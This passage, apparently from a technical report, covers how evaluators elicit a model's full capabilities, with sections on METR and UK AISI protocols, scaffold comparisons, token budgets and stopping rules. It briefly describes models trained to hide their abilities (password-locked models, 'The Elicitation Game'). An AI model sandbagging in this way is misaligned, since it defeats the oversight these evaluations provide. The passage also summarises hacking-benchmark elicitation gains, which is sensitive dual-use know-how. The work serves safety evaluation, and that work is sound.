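Large differences in score between runs of the same task also need explaining. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The average is 3.3, which describes none of the runs. Scores may vary this much because the instructions are ambiguous, a tool sometimes crashes, or a lucky guess can earn a high score.

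A dev score far above the test score suggests that the team has overfitted its prompts and scaffold to the dev tasks. More tuning of the same kind would make this worse. METR recommends trying a less overfitted agent on the test set to check whether the tuning has lowered the test score.

Sometimes evaluators are using a faulty copy of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a hosting company may serve a degraded version, such as one with a shorter context window or less precise weights. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a familiar reference model, or on a password-locked model, which is trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password.

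The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. A mediocre scaffold that handles short tasks well and long ones badly would produce the expected curve, steady results, and matching dev and test scores, but the results would still understate what the model can do.

### The UK AI Security Institute's protocol

UK AISI introduced its protocol in July 2025, after two months of standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments. METR's guidelines are mainly about handling failures, while UK AISI treats each attempt to improve a model's performance as an experiment. It published its protocol as a checklist, alongside a summary of the main requirements.

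Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. Without a baseline, they can't tell how much the new scaffold contributed to a score. They also guard against data leakage, in which information from the test tasks gets into the tuning, and against differences between the tuning and test tasks that could mislead them.

UK AISI teams report negative results as well as positive ones, in a shared format. UK AISI says this is to avoid duplicated work and refine its collective approach, but it also helps others judge whether a team stopped too early. If ten different scaffolds all fail to improve the score, that is some evidence that the model is near its limit with that kind of method. If a report mentions only a scaffold that worked, readers can't tell whether the team tried one scaffold or eleven.

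Under the checklist, researchers should also find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. UK AISI treats some of the more intuitive parts as evolving norms. Its summary gives no rule for deciding when a team has exhausted the techniques, so METR's stopping condition, though loose, is more definite.

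Outsiders need to see much of this record. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation techniques and any results under alternative conditions. The standard grades only the reporting, so a developer could score well by clearly describing weak elicitation.

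### What outsiders can't rule out without fine-tuning

Many outside evaluators can't complete even the first step of METR's guidelines, because developers don't let them fine-tune the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators prompt the model and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data and a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives evaluators a full view of those workings and lets them change the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise.

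Developers have reason to be careful, because the training data and bypass methods that evaluators develop could help attackers if leaked, and grey-box access may reveal trade secrets such as the model's size. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain these risks. For instance, evaluators can fine-tune a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

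If evaluators can't fine-tune a model, the developer can partly make up for this by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Evaluators need only black-box access to test this version, and using it removes refusals, one of the most common spurious failures. They still can't rule out that fine-tuning on a small dataset would fix other spurious failures, or that specialised data would remove a failure they had classed as real. Their finding therefore applies at most to people who can't fine-tune the model either. It doesn't cover a thief who has the weights, the developer's own staff, or customers if the developer sells fine-tuning.

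*The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide their abilities and then tried to recover them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of one type of model. That type was designed to resist elicitation, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models need fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also fail, according to *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, because it may need too many examples or because a model may do better with strategies humans don't use than by imitating human demonstrations.

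External evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that they were given one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the EU's code of practice at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build custom scaffolds or rerun failed tests. METR's procedure requires both, so an evaluator with a week of black-box access can report a useful lower bound but rarely meet the stopping condition.

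### Two declarations and a second team

Evaluators who complete the procedure write a report that explains each test run that scored below the maximum and discusses any warning signs. METR then asks them to make the two declarations. In the first, about easy improvements, they state that they don't think another team is likely to improve significantly on their test score. In the second, about the safety margin, they state that their projection of what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time will not fall significantly short of the truth.

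The first declaration requires evaluators to state only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might do so. An inexperienced team knows fewer approaches, so it can honestly make the declaration more easily.

METR proposes having a second team try to improve the model's performance significantly. If that team succeeds quickly with a well-known method, the first team's elicitation was inadequate. If it fails, how informative the result is depends on the second team's skill and independence, since two teams with the same scaffold and habits will tend to miss the same things. METR also suggests measuring the model's actual performance later and comparing it with the projection. It describes both as retrospective checks, so they may come too late for the release decision. But the gains they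 record would give later evaluators a better basis than intuition for estimating how much they have missed.

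## How much further elicitation has gained in past studies

Researchers have measured the gains from further elicitation for a few models and tests. A second attempt at elicitation sometimes hardly improved on the first score and sometimes doubled or tripled it. Much of this variation comes from how good the first attempt was.

### Gains measured in training compute

The figure UK AISI cites, an improvement worth five to twenty times more training compute, matches the main finding of *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares techniques that other researchers had tested on different benchmarks. Because ten extra points on a maths test may represent more or less progress than ten on a knowledge quiz, it converts each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would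 have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

To calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, researchers score a model trained with compute C, first without the technique and then with it. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the second score without the technique. The gain is C′/C.

Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. On a set of school maths problems, it improved a Google model with 62 billion parameters more than enlarging the model to 540 billion parameters did. Google had trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute. The gain from prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute about ninefold.

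Most of the techniques gave more than a fivefold gain, and some gave more than a twentyfold gain. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some techniques made the model a hundred times more expensive to run. The gain from a single technique varied widely between tests. Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine gave more than a twentyfold gain on factual and maths questions but no gain on translation, even though one of the tools was a translator.

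Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who may have chosen benchmarks that favored their own techniques. The 540-billion-parameter model was also trained on too little text for its size, which understated the benefit of making it larger and overstated the benefit of prompting. They found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting with newer models.

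The unit can also mislead, because when extra training barely helps on a test, even a small improvement counts as a huge amount of compute. One of their estimates for a maths benchmark was 1.2 million, and they call some of these figures implausibly high.

To use a compute-equivalent gain in the stopping inequality, an evaluator needs to know how the time horizon grows with training compute, because a gain of five does not necessarily make the horizon five times as long. The techniques date from 2020 to 2023. Developers now train their models to follow instructions, reason step by step and use tools, so an evaluator mostly can't get those gains again.

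### A forecast of later gains

A developer that releases a model's weights also needs to know how much capability other people will add over the following years. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment. They listed techniques by date, guessed how much each helped on an average task, and grouped them into five kinds.

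The hard part was combining them. Two techniques may fix the same weakness, so multiplying their gains would count the fix twice. Lifland, Becker and Campos sorted the five group totals from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total gain = G₁ × G₂^0.6 × G₃^0.36 × G₄^0.216 × G₅^0.13

The exponents are successive powers of 0.6, a number they call arbitrary, and the combined gain depends heavily on it. By October 2023 their group totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which the formula combines into a gain of about 45,000. Using 0.3 instead of 0.6 gives about 1,200, and multiplying the totals without a discount gives about 860 million.

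Lifland and colleagues' central estimate was that the combined gain grew tenfold a year. Other values they considered defensible gave growth of fourfold to fortyfold a year. They ask readers not to take the number too seriously, and recommend measuring mainly raw performance in future work. They also expect a ceiling on the gain for some tasks, since it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming without retraining it.

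### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR published an experiment that did measure raw performance. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and making rough numerical estimates without internet access. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

METR started with the base version of GPT-4, before OpenAI's post-training (which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant). This version succeeded on 5% of tasks in a simple scaffold with two tools. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold.

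To improve on that, METR then switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the final version, GPT-4 proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. This raised the score to 38%.

OpenAI's post-training raised the odds of success about eightfold, or three doublings. METR gained roughly as much by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own elicitation work added only half a doubling, possibly because OpenAI had already fixed most of the easy faults. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

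METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent. The last step, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant, so the data can't rule out that METR's work added nothing, or that it added about 16 points.

The results were also biased in both directions. METR had favoured tasks on which its agents had some success, which may have exaggerated the differences between them. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 25-point step may be too large. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, and it left out obvious methods such as training the model on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not specifically dangerous ones. OpenAI had probably done less to improve GPT-4 at dangerous tasks, so there may have been more left to gain on them. METR expected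 that substantial room for improvement remained.

### Do commercial scaffolds do better?

METR still uses general-purpose scaffolds for most of its time-horizon measurements, and critics say this understates what people can do with the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their scaffolds for programmers, Claude Code and Codex, and have optimised them for their own models. If those scaffolds are much better, METR's measured horizons are too short.

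In February 2026, METR reported a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold, which generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them.

METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. If anything, Triframe looked better than Codex, but neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had also shown no major improvement.

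METR's explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking and correcting the work as they go, whereas its test tasks run without human input. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. This explains why the commercial scaffolds didn't do better, but it only partly answers the critics. If the danger is a person guiding the model through an attack, a test without human input may still understate what the two can do together.

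METR also looked for faults in its own comparison. In case Claude Code needed more tokens, METR quadrupled its budget to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. METR thought that prompts telling the agents not to give up early might help moderately. It also thought the GPT-5-Codex model might suit Codex better than GPT-5 did, but doubted that switching would more than double the horizon. A possible doubling is much less worrying for a model five doublings below a threshold than for one a single doubling below.

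### The same model and scaffold, with the opposite result

In December 2025, Claude Code had made a very large difference to the same model's results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers (Kapoor, 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*). Kapoor's team, which runs the Princeton-based Holistic Agent Leaderboard, had just published its own scores for Opus 4.5. According to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, the model solved 42% of the hard tasks in the team's CORE-Agent scaffold and 33% in its general-purpose one.

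About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that an updated scaffold using Claude Code did far better. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists a score of 78% and a cost of $87, compared with $169 for the CORE-Agent run. The odds of success had risen nearly fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. The team spent three days checking the result and declared the benchmark solved.

Some of the improvement came from better grading. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's page for the benchmark, notes that the new scaffold's lead was especially large after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand. A high score can also make a model look better than it is. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use CORE-Bench to argue that accuracy alone doesn't capture other things worth studying, including whether agents take shortcuts.

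The most likely reason the two comparisons disagree is that their baselines differed. METR's scaffolds already suited the models, whereas CORE-Agent did not suit Opus 4.5. But Kapoor's team were experienced evaluators who had tried two scaffolds on the model, and they could not have told from a score of 42% that one person could nearly double it within days.

### Hacking tests

Some of the largest known improvements are in hacking, where a low score is an important part of the case for releasing a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than developers measured before release.

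In an early case, models had succeeded at one kind of memory attack 5% of the time and at another 24% of the time on tests published by Meta. Google's Project Zero raised those rates to 100% and 76%, using changes that Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe as straightforward in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research describe such an improvement in more detail in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They used InterCode-CTF, a set of flag-finding puzzles at high-school level. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles in the benchmark's basic set-up, which allowed ten actions and cut every output to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

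The team gave the model its full history and longer outputs, installed the software it kept trying to use, and made it write commands in a valid format. They had it reason before each action and plan partway through, and allowed 30 turns and five attempts per task. GPT-4o then solved 79 of the 85 tasks. According to Petrov and Volkov, the work took five weeks.

Most of these fixes address what METR calls spurious failures. Extra attempts explain only part of the improvement, since ten attempts in the basic set-up solved 43 tasks. The fixes also overlapped. The team's best agent, which used a stronger model for planning, solved 81 tasks, and removing any single improvement to the set-up reduced that total by between two and eight. Lifland and colleagues also had to guess how to account for such overlap.

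The paper's main comparison is between its best agent's 95% and the 29% and 40% reported in earlier studies. Those studies used Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4, so the comparison reflects different models as well as better elicitation. Turtayev and colleagues also suspect that some of the puzzles were in the GPT models' training data. That would raise the basic set-up's score too, so it probably doesn't account for most of the difference between that set-up and the best agent.

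*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports gains of more than 40% on the same benchmark for under $36 of computing. Refining the prompt over several rounds worked better than running the agent repeatedly.

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov opened elicitation to outsiders through a contest with 20 hacking challenges and $7,500 in prize money. They set the difficulty so that Palisade's agent from the InterCode work would solve about half the challenges, but it solved 14. Four of the seven agents entered solved 19 each. Of those four, one took its developer 17 hours to design, another took about 500, and a third was Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of challenge. Petrov and Volkov don't report which model each agent used, so better models may explain some of the differences.

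A week later, several of the same agents entered a second contest. Palisade's Claude Code scaffold solved 5 of 62 challenges, while the agent that had taken 500 hours solved 20. About two-thirds of the challenges required working with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. The scaffold had scored nearly perfectly in the first contest, but an evaluator who tested only that scaffold would have badly underestimated what AI agents could do in the second.

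### Fine-tuning for the dangerous task

Fine-tuning a model for a specific dangerous capability should, in principle, draw out more of that capability than changing the model's prompts or scaffold. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges.

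The resulting models still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached High, even with fine-tuning that used OpenAI's own training software.

OpenAI's attempt is more useful for deciding when to stop than the size of any gain, because it directly tests whether a strong attempt crosses the threshold. Few attackers could match OpenAI's software and staff. But this was one team's attempt using mid-2025 methods, and the company wanted to release the model.

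### Why an average gain is not an upper bound

The table puts these results in doublings of the odds of success where the scores allow it.

| Method | Model and test | Result | Doublings of the odds | Was the baseline well elicited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4, METR's 195 tasks | 5% to 30% | 3.0 | No, a base model with a day or two of prompting |
| Tools, prompts and choosing among actions | GPT-4, METR's 195 tasks | 30% to 38% | 0.5, not significant | Partly, a competently trained model in a simple scaffold |
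| Claude Code in place of ReAct | Opus 4.5, METR's time-horizon tasks | No clear difference | About 0 | Yes |
| Codex in place of Triframe | GPT-5, METR's time-horizon tasks | No clear difference | About 0 | Yes |
| Claude Code in place of CORE-Agent | Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 42% to 78% | 2.3 | No, though this was not obvious beforehand |
| Prompts, tools, more turns and attempts | GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 26 to 79 of 85 tasks | 4.9 | No, short outputs and ten turns |
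| Fine-tuning for biology and hacking | gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's tests | Stayed below High | Not comparable | Not a before-and-after test |

Allowing for the average gain in these studies would have been enough in only three of the five comparable cases. That average is about 1.5 doublings, leaving out the first row, which measures the developer's own training, and the last, which has no comparable figure. The allowance would have been 0.8 doublings too small on CORE-Bench and 3.4 too small on InterCode-CTF.

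Five results are too few to set an upper bound, which has to hold even in the worst case. They also aren't a random sample. Teams that beat an evaluator's score are more likely to publish than teams that try and fail, which pushes the average up. But each figure covers only what one team found, so the full elicitation gap may be larger.

The quality of the baseline is a better guide to further gains than the average from past studies. A team that has removed the spurious failures, tried several good scaffolds and seen little difference between them has some reason to expect a small further gain, as METR found. A team with one scaffold and many unexplained failures should allow for several doublings. Evaluators often learn that a baseline was weak only when somebody beats it. A team near a threshold therefore needs a second team like METR's before it relies on the smaller allowance.

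## Telling a plateau from a small budget or too few runs

Evaluators can check one part of their own elicitation without a second team by plotting the model's score against the tokens it used. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the result depends on where they happened to set the budget. If it had levelled off, they have some reason to stop adding tokens, although a curve can level off for reasons unrelated to the model's limits.

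### Drawing the curve

One set of runs is enough for the whole curve. Evaluators give every run a large budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. The score at any smaller budget t is then:

S(t) = runs that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all runs

Any run still unfinished after t tokens counts as a failure at that budget. Suppose ten runs each have a budget of 50 million tokens, and five succeed, after 1, 2, 4, 12 and 30 million tokens. The score is 30% at 5 million tokens, 40% at 20 million and 50% at 50 million.

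This method can understate how well the model would do if it were actually given the smaller budget. Some of the curves in METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max results jump just before the limit, because METR's scaffold reminds a model to submit its solution when its tokens are nearly gone. With a limit of 5 million tokens, the reminder would have come much earlier, and some of the successes might have too. Evaluators who see a late jump should read the transcripts to see whether the model solved something new or only submitted work it had already finished.

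### When a rising curve looks flat

The choice of axis can make steady gains look like a plateau. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the AI security company Irregular, reported that each doubling of the token budget raised success on hacking tasks by about the same number of points. These results form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same width, but seem to flatten on a linear one. If each doubling adds four points, an extra million tokens adds four points at a budget of 1 million but less than 0.2 points at 32 million.

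Evaluators also need a rule for how flat is flat enough. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure the growth at the end of the curve:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They count a curve as flattening if g is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling must add less than about 0.3 points.

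Chance can easily move a curve past that threshold. The study's hacking curves are based on 71 tasks with five runs each. A curve counts as rising if two of those 355 runs succeed in the last doubling, but as flat if only one does. The study has only 12 maths problems, so one late success in 60 runs is enough for a maths curve to count as rising. McFadyen and colleagues call the rule a descriptive convention, and it is too sensitive to be the only basis for deciding whether to stop.

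### Runs that end at the token limit

When a run hits its token limit, evaluators learn only that the model had not succeeded by then. Statisticians call this a *censored*, or cut-off, observation. If an engineer ends a test of light bulbs after 1,000 hours, recording the bulbs still burning as having died at that point would underestimate the average lifetime. Evaluators can correctly count a cut-off run as a failure when measuring what the model can do with that many tokens, but not when measuring what it can do at all.

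Evaluators should therefore count cut-off runs separately from runs that ended for other reasons. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, did this for three Claude Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4). They changed the usual set-up by giving each run 5 to 30 million tokens, using *context compaction*, and letting the model submit up to 999 answers per run. In context compaction, the model replaces the early part of a long run with its own summary so that the run can continue beyond the context window. They ended a run early if a second model judged that the first was repeating itself.

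The table covers the runs in which the model learned whether each answer was correct. The gain is the increase in score from the top of the usual published budget to the tested budget.

| Test | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Solved | Stopped for repeating answers | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.2 | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
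| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1M | 10M | 11.9 | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 15.5 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |

The last column puts an upper bound on how much a larger token budget alone could have added. On SWE-Bench Pro, even if every run that hit the token limit had gone on to succeed, the score would have risen only from 68.7% to 69.0%. On TerminalBench, the score could have reached 79%, so the small gain there is weaker evidence of a plateau. On a fifth test, of medical advice, the score rose about half a point between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, and almost no runs reached the limit.

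These ceilings are accurate only if the runs stopped for repetition would have failed anyway. The evaluators used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, to detect repetitive answers, and some of the runs stopped this way might have recovered with a better prompt. The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore partly a product of the evaluators' rule for ending runs.

On SWE-Bench Pro, allowing several answers helped much more than adding tokens did. Averaged over runs with and without feedback, the score rose by 14.4 points from the first answer to the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose by 25.2 points when the model learned whether its answers were correct and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see at once whether an exploit worked, but much less so for someone following a laboratory protocol, who may not find out for weeks. Without feedback,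 someone would have to pick out the correct answer, because the study gave credit if any answer was right.

The curve for single long runs can be flat even when splitting the same tokens among several shorter runs would raise the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run of 5 million tokens solved about 42% of the questions, while ten runs of 500,000 tokens together solved 61%, counting a question as solved if any run solved it. On the maths and software tests, ten shorter runs solved only three to six percentage points more than one long run.

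### Why token limits hit the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens, so any fixed token limit cuts them off first. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve them, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, and the comparison can't include tasks no model had solved.

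Suppose a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens and token use grows in proportion to the time a human would need. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the model can make a full attempt at tasks of up to five hours but cannot finish a 20-hour task, however capable it is. If the decision threshold is a 16-hour horizon, the limit prevents the model from finishing the tasks that would show whether it has crossed that threshold.

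One real example is AISI's test "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that ends in the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Even budgets that large may be small for the work involved. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute because a task is larger from using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. McFadyen and colleagues allowed attempts at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens and list a cost cap of about $80. At an assumed $100 an hour, the human expert would cost $2,000, so METR's minimum budget of twice the human cost would be $4,000.

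### What AISI and Irregular found

For the March study, AISI and Irregular each tested models released before November 2025 and newer ones on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps in which the model acts and sees the result. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones from the larger budgets. According to AISI's July post, the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million tokens.

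McFadyen and colleagues reuse AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). By the study's rule, all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so none of their scores is an upper limit. In March AISI warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would be three doublings of the odds of success, twice the average gain in the elicitation studies described earlier.

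The AISI and Irregular results cover only hacking, and the samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

Individual runs were affordable, with AISI's costing about $10 on average and always less than $60. To choose a budget, Irregular proposes *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest.

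The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good estimate of what a thrifty attacker would spend, but it can be too low for finding a model's limit. Suppose 100 runs cost $200 at a small budget and produce 20 successes, or $10 each. At a larger budget, 100 runs cost $800 and produce 25 successes, or $32 each. The five extra successes cost $120 each, which many people would pay for a serious attack.

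### Why METR saw little gain beyond 5 million tokens

METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seems to contradict this. The model improved modestly between 5 and 32 million tokens per attempt, and METR concluded that the models it had plotted were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

Part of the conflict is in the wording. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve rising if it gains more than one point per tenfold increase, and a "modest" gain may still exceed that. The model's generation probably doesn't explain the rest, because AISI's ten models include GPT-5.1 Codex, which is also from November 2025 and was still improving on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens.

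The scaffolds differed, and METR warns against comparing absolute token counts across them. OpenAI's interface did not return several candidate actions from one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. But this makes the early plateau harder to explain, since 5 million tokens would have covered fewer steps than usual. A lack of context compaction could also have caused the plateau. One of the two scaffolds that appeared to do worse in METR's trials had compaction, though METR had spent much less time refining that scaffold and could not run it on exactly the same tasks.

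The tasks are the most likely explanation. McFadyen and colleagues used the same scaffold and models throughout, and the curves still flattened early on some tests and kept rising on others. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its work and recover from mistakes. Software tasks often allow that too, so the length of METR's tasks may matter more. Very few of them take people longer than 20 hours, and a curve will flatten if the test contains few tasks that need more tokens. Settling the question would require running METR's tasks in AISI's scaffold and AISI's tasks in METR's.

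Until then, METR's plateau gives little reason to test the same model's hacking skills with only 5 million tokens.

### How a fixed budget distorts the trend

If newer models make better use of extra tokens, a small fixed budget understates their capabilities more than those of older models. Suppose an old model has a time horizon of one hour at any budget, and its successor reaches two hours with a small budget and four with a large one. The time horizon then doubles once between the two models at the small budget and twice at the large one.

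In AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased frontier models' time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

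Both errors make a team more likely to stop too early. A team testing at 2.5 million tokens would place the frontier model 2.8 doublings too low and allow too little for progress before the next evaluation. Evaluators can also overestimate progress if they give each new model a larger budget and compare its score with old results from small budgets, because some of the apparent gain will come from the budget.

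McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range. Evaluators often can't do this with published results, because 42 of the 61 sources the study reviewed did not state a token limit. The budget at which an older model levelled off is a poor guide to the budget a new model needs. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. But on FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving with more tokens.

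### Deciding how many runs are enough

A large token budget doesn't help if evaluators make too few runs. *Optstop*, Pilditch's program for deciding when to stop repeated runs, has a stabilisation rule as well as the precision rule described earlier, which stops once the credible interval narrows to a target width. The stabilisation rule fits a line to the recent widths and stops when the slope is close to zero and not getting steeper. It is for noisy tests that would need an impractical number of runs to reach the target width.

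A stable interval can still be wide, so evaluators who stop under this rule should report the width. The rule has been tested little. None of Pilditch's nine trial settings would have triggered it with the default values, and he checked it separately on synthetic data with a much looser setting. The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

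Evaluators can try the program at little risk. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests applying it first to a finished evaluation, then running it alongside a full evaluation to record when it would have stopped, and only then letting it stop runs. The tasks should be in random order, because otherwise the early ones may not represent the rest.

### Rare successes

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2% of attempts. Evaluators who made 50 independent attempts would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no successes. With five attempts per task, as in many of the runs above, that chance would be 90%. They would need 149 attempts to bring it below 5%. At AISI's average cost of $10 a run, that comes to about $1,500 for one task and $106,000 for a suite of 71.

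A 2% success rate might barely hinder an attacker who can try 200 times and can tell when an attempt has worked, because the chance of at least one success is then 98%. If each failure raises an alarm, though, the same rate may be of little use.

Pilditch tested optstop's safeguard for very low success rates on synthetic data. When the true rate was 0.65%, the program stopped after 120 runs without the safeguard and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply below 10% for this test. Under the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it, and a model with a true rate of 2% is above that threshold anyway.

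An average can also hide a rare success. A 2% average could mean that the model solves every task 2% of the time, or that it always solves one task in 50 and never solves the others. Once the average for a group of tasks is precise enough, optstop skips any tasks in the group that it has not yet tried. If it has tried half the group by then, it has an even chance of having skipped the only task the model can solve. Evaluators can reduce this risk by putting the most dangerous tasks in groups of their own.

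### Precise results from the wrong set-up

More runs reduce only the measurement error in the stopping inequality. For n independent runs with success rate p, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. At that success rate, the standard error is 4.9 points after 100 runs and 0.5 points after 10,000. The extra 9,900 runs would not have shown that a different scaffold and some corrected grading could nearly double the score.

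A token limit can have the same effect. Based on AISI's findings, 1,000 attempts at The Last Ones with 20 million tokens each would probably all have failed. Standard statistics would then put the success rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for attempts of that length.

Evaluators can use the score's distance from the threshold to decide what to try next. If the score is 42%, give or take ten points, and the threshold is 70%, extra runs are very unlikely to change the verdict, but a larger budget or another scaffold might.

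## Comparing the gain still needed with the trend

To judge whether better elicitation could cover the required gain, evaluators can compare it with past elicitation gains and with the model trend.

### Four steps

1. Evaluators fit the model trend.
2. They add the new model's score and see how far it lies from the line.
3. They compute the required gain.
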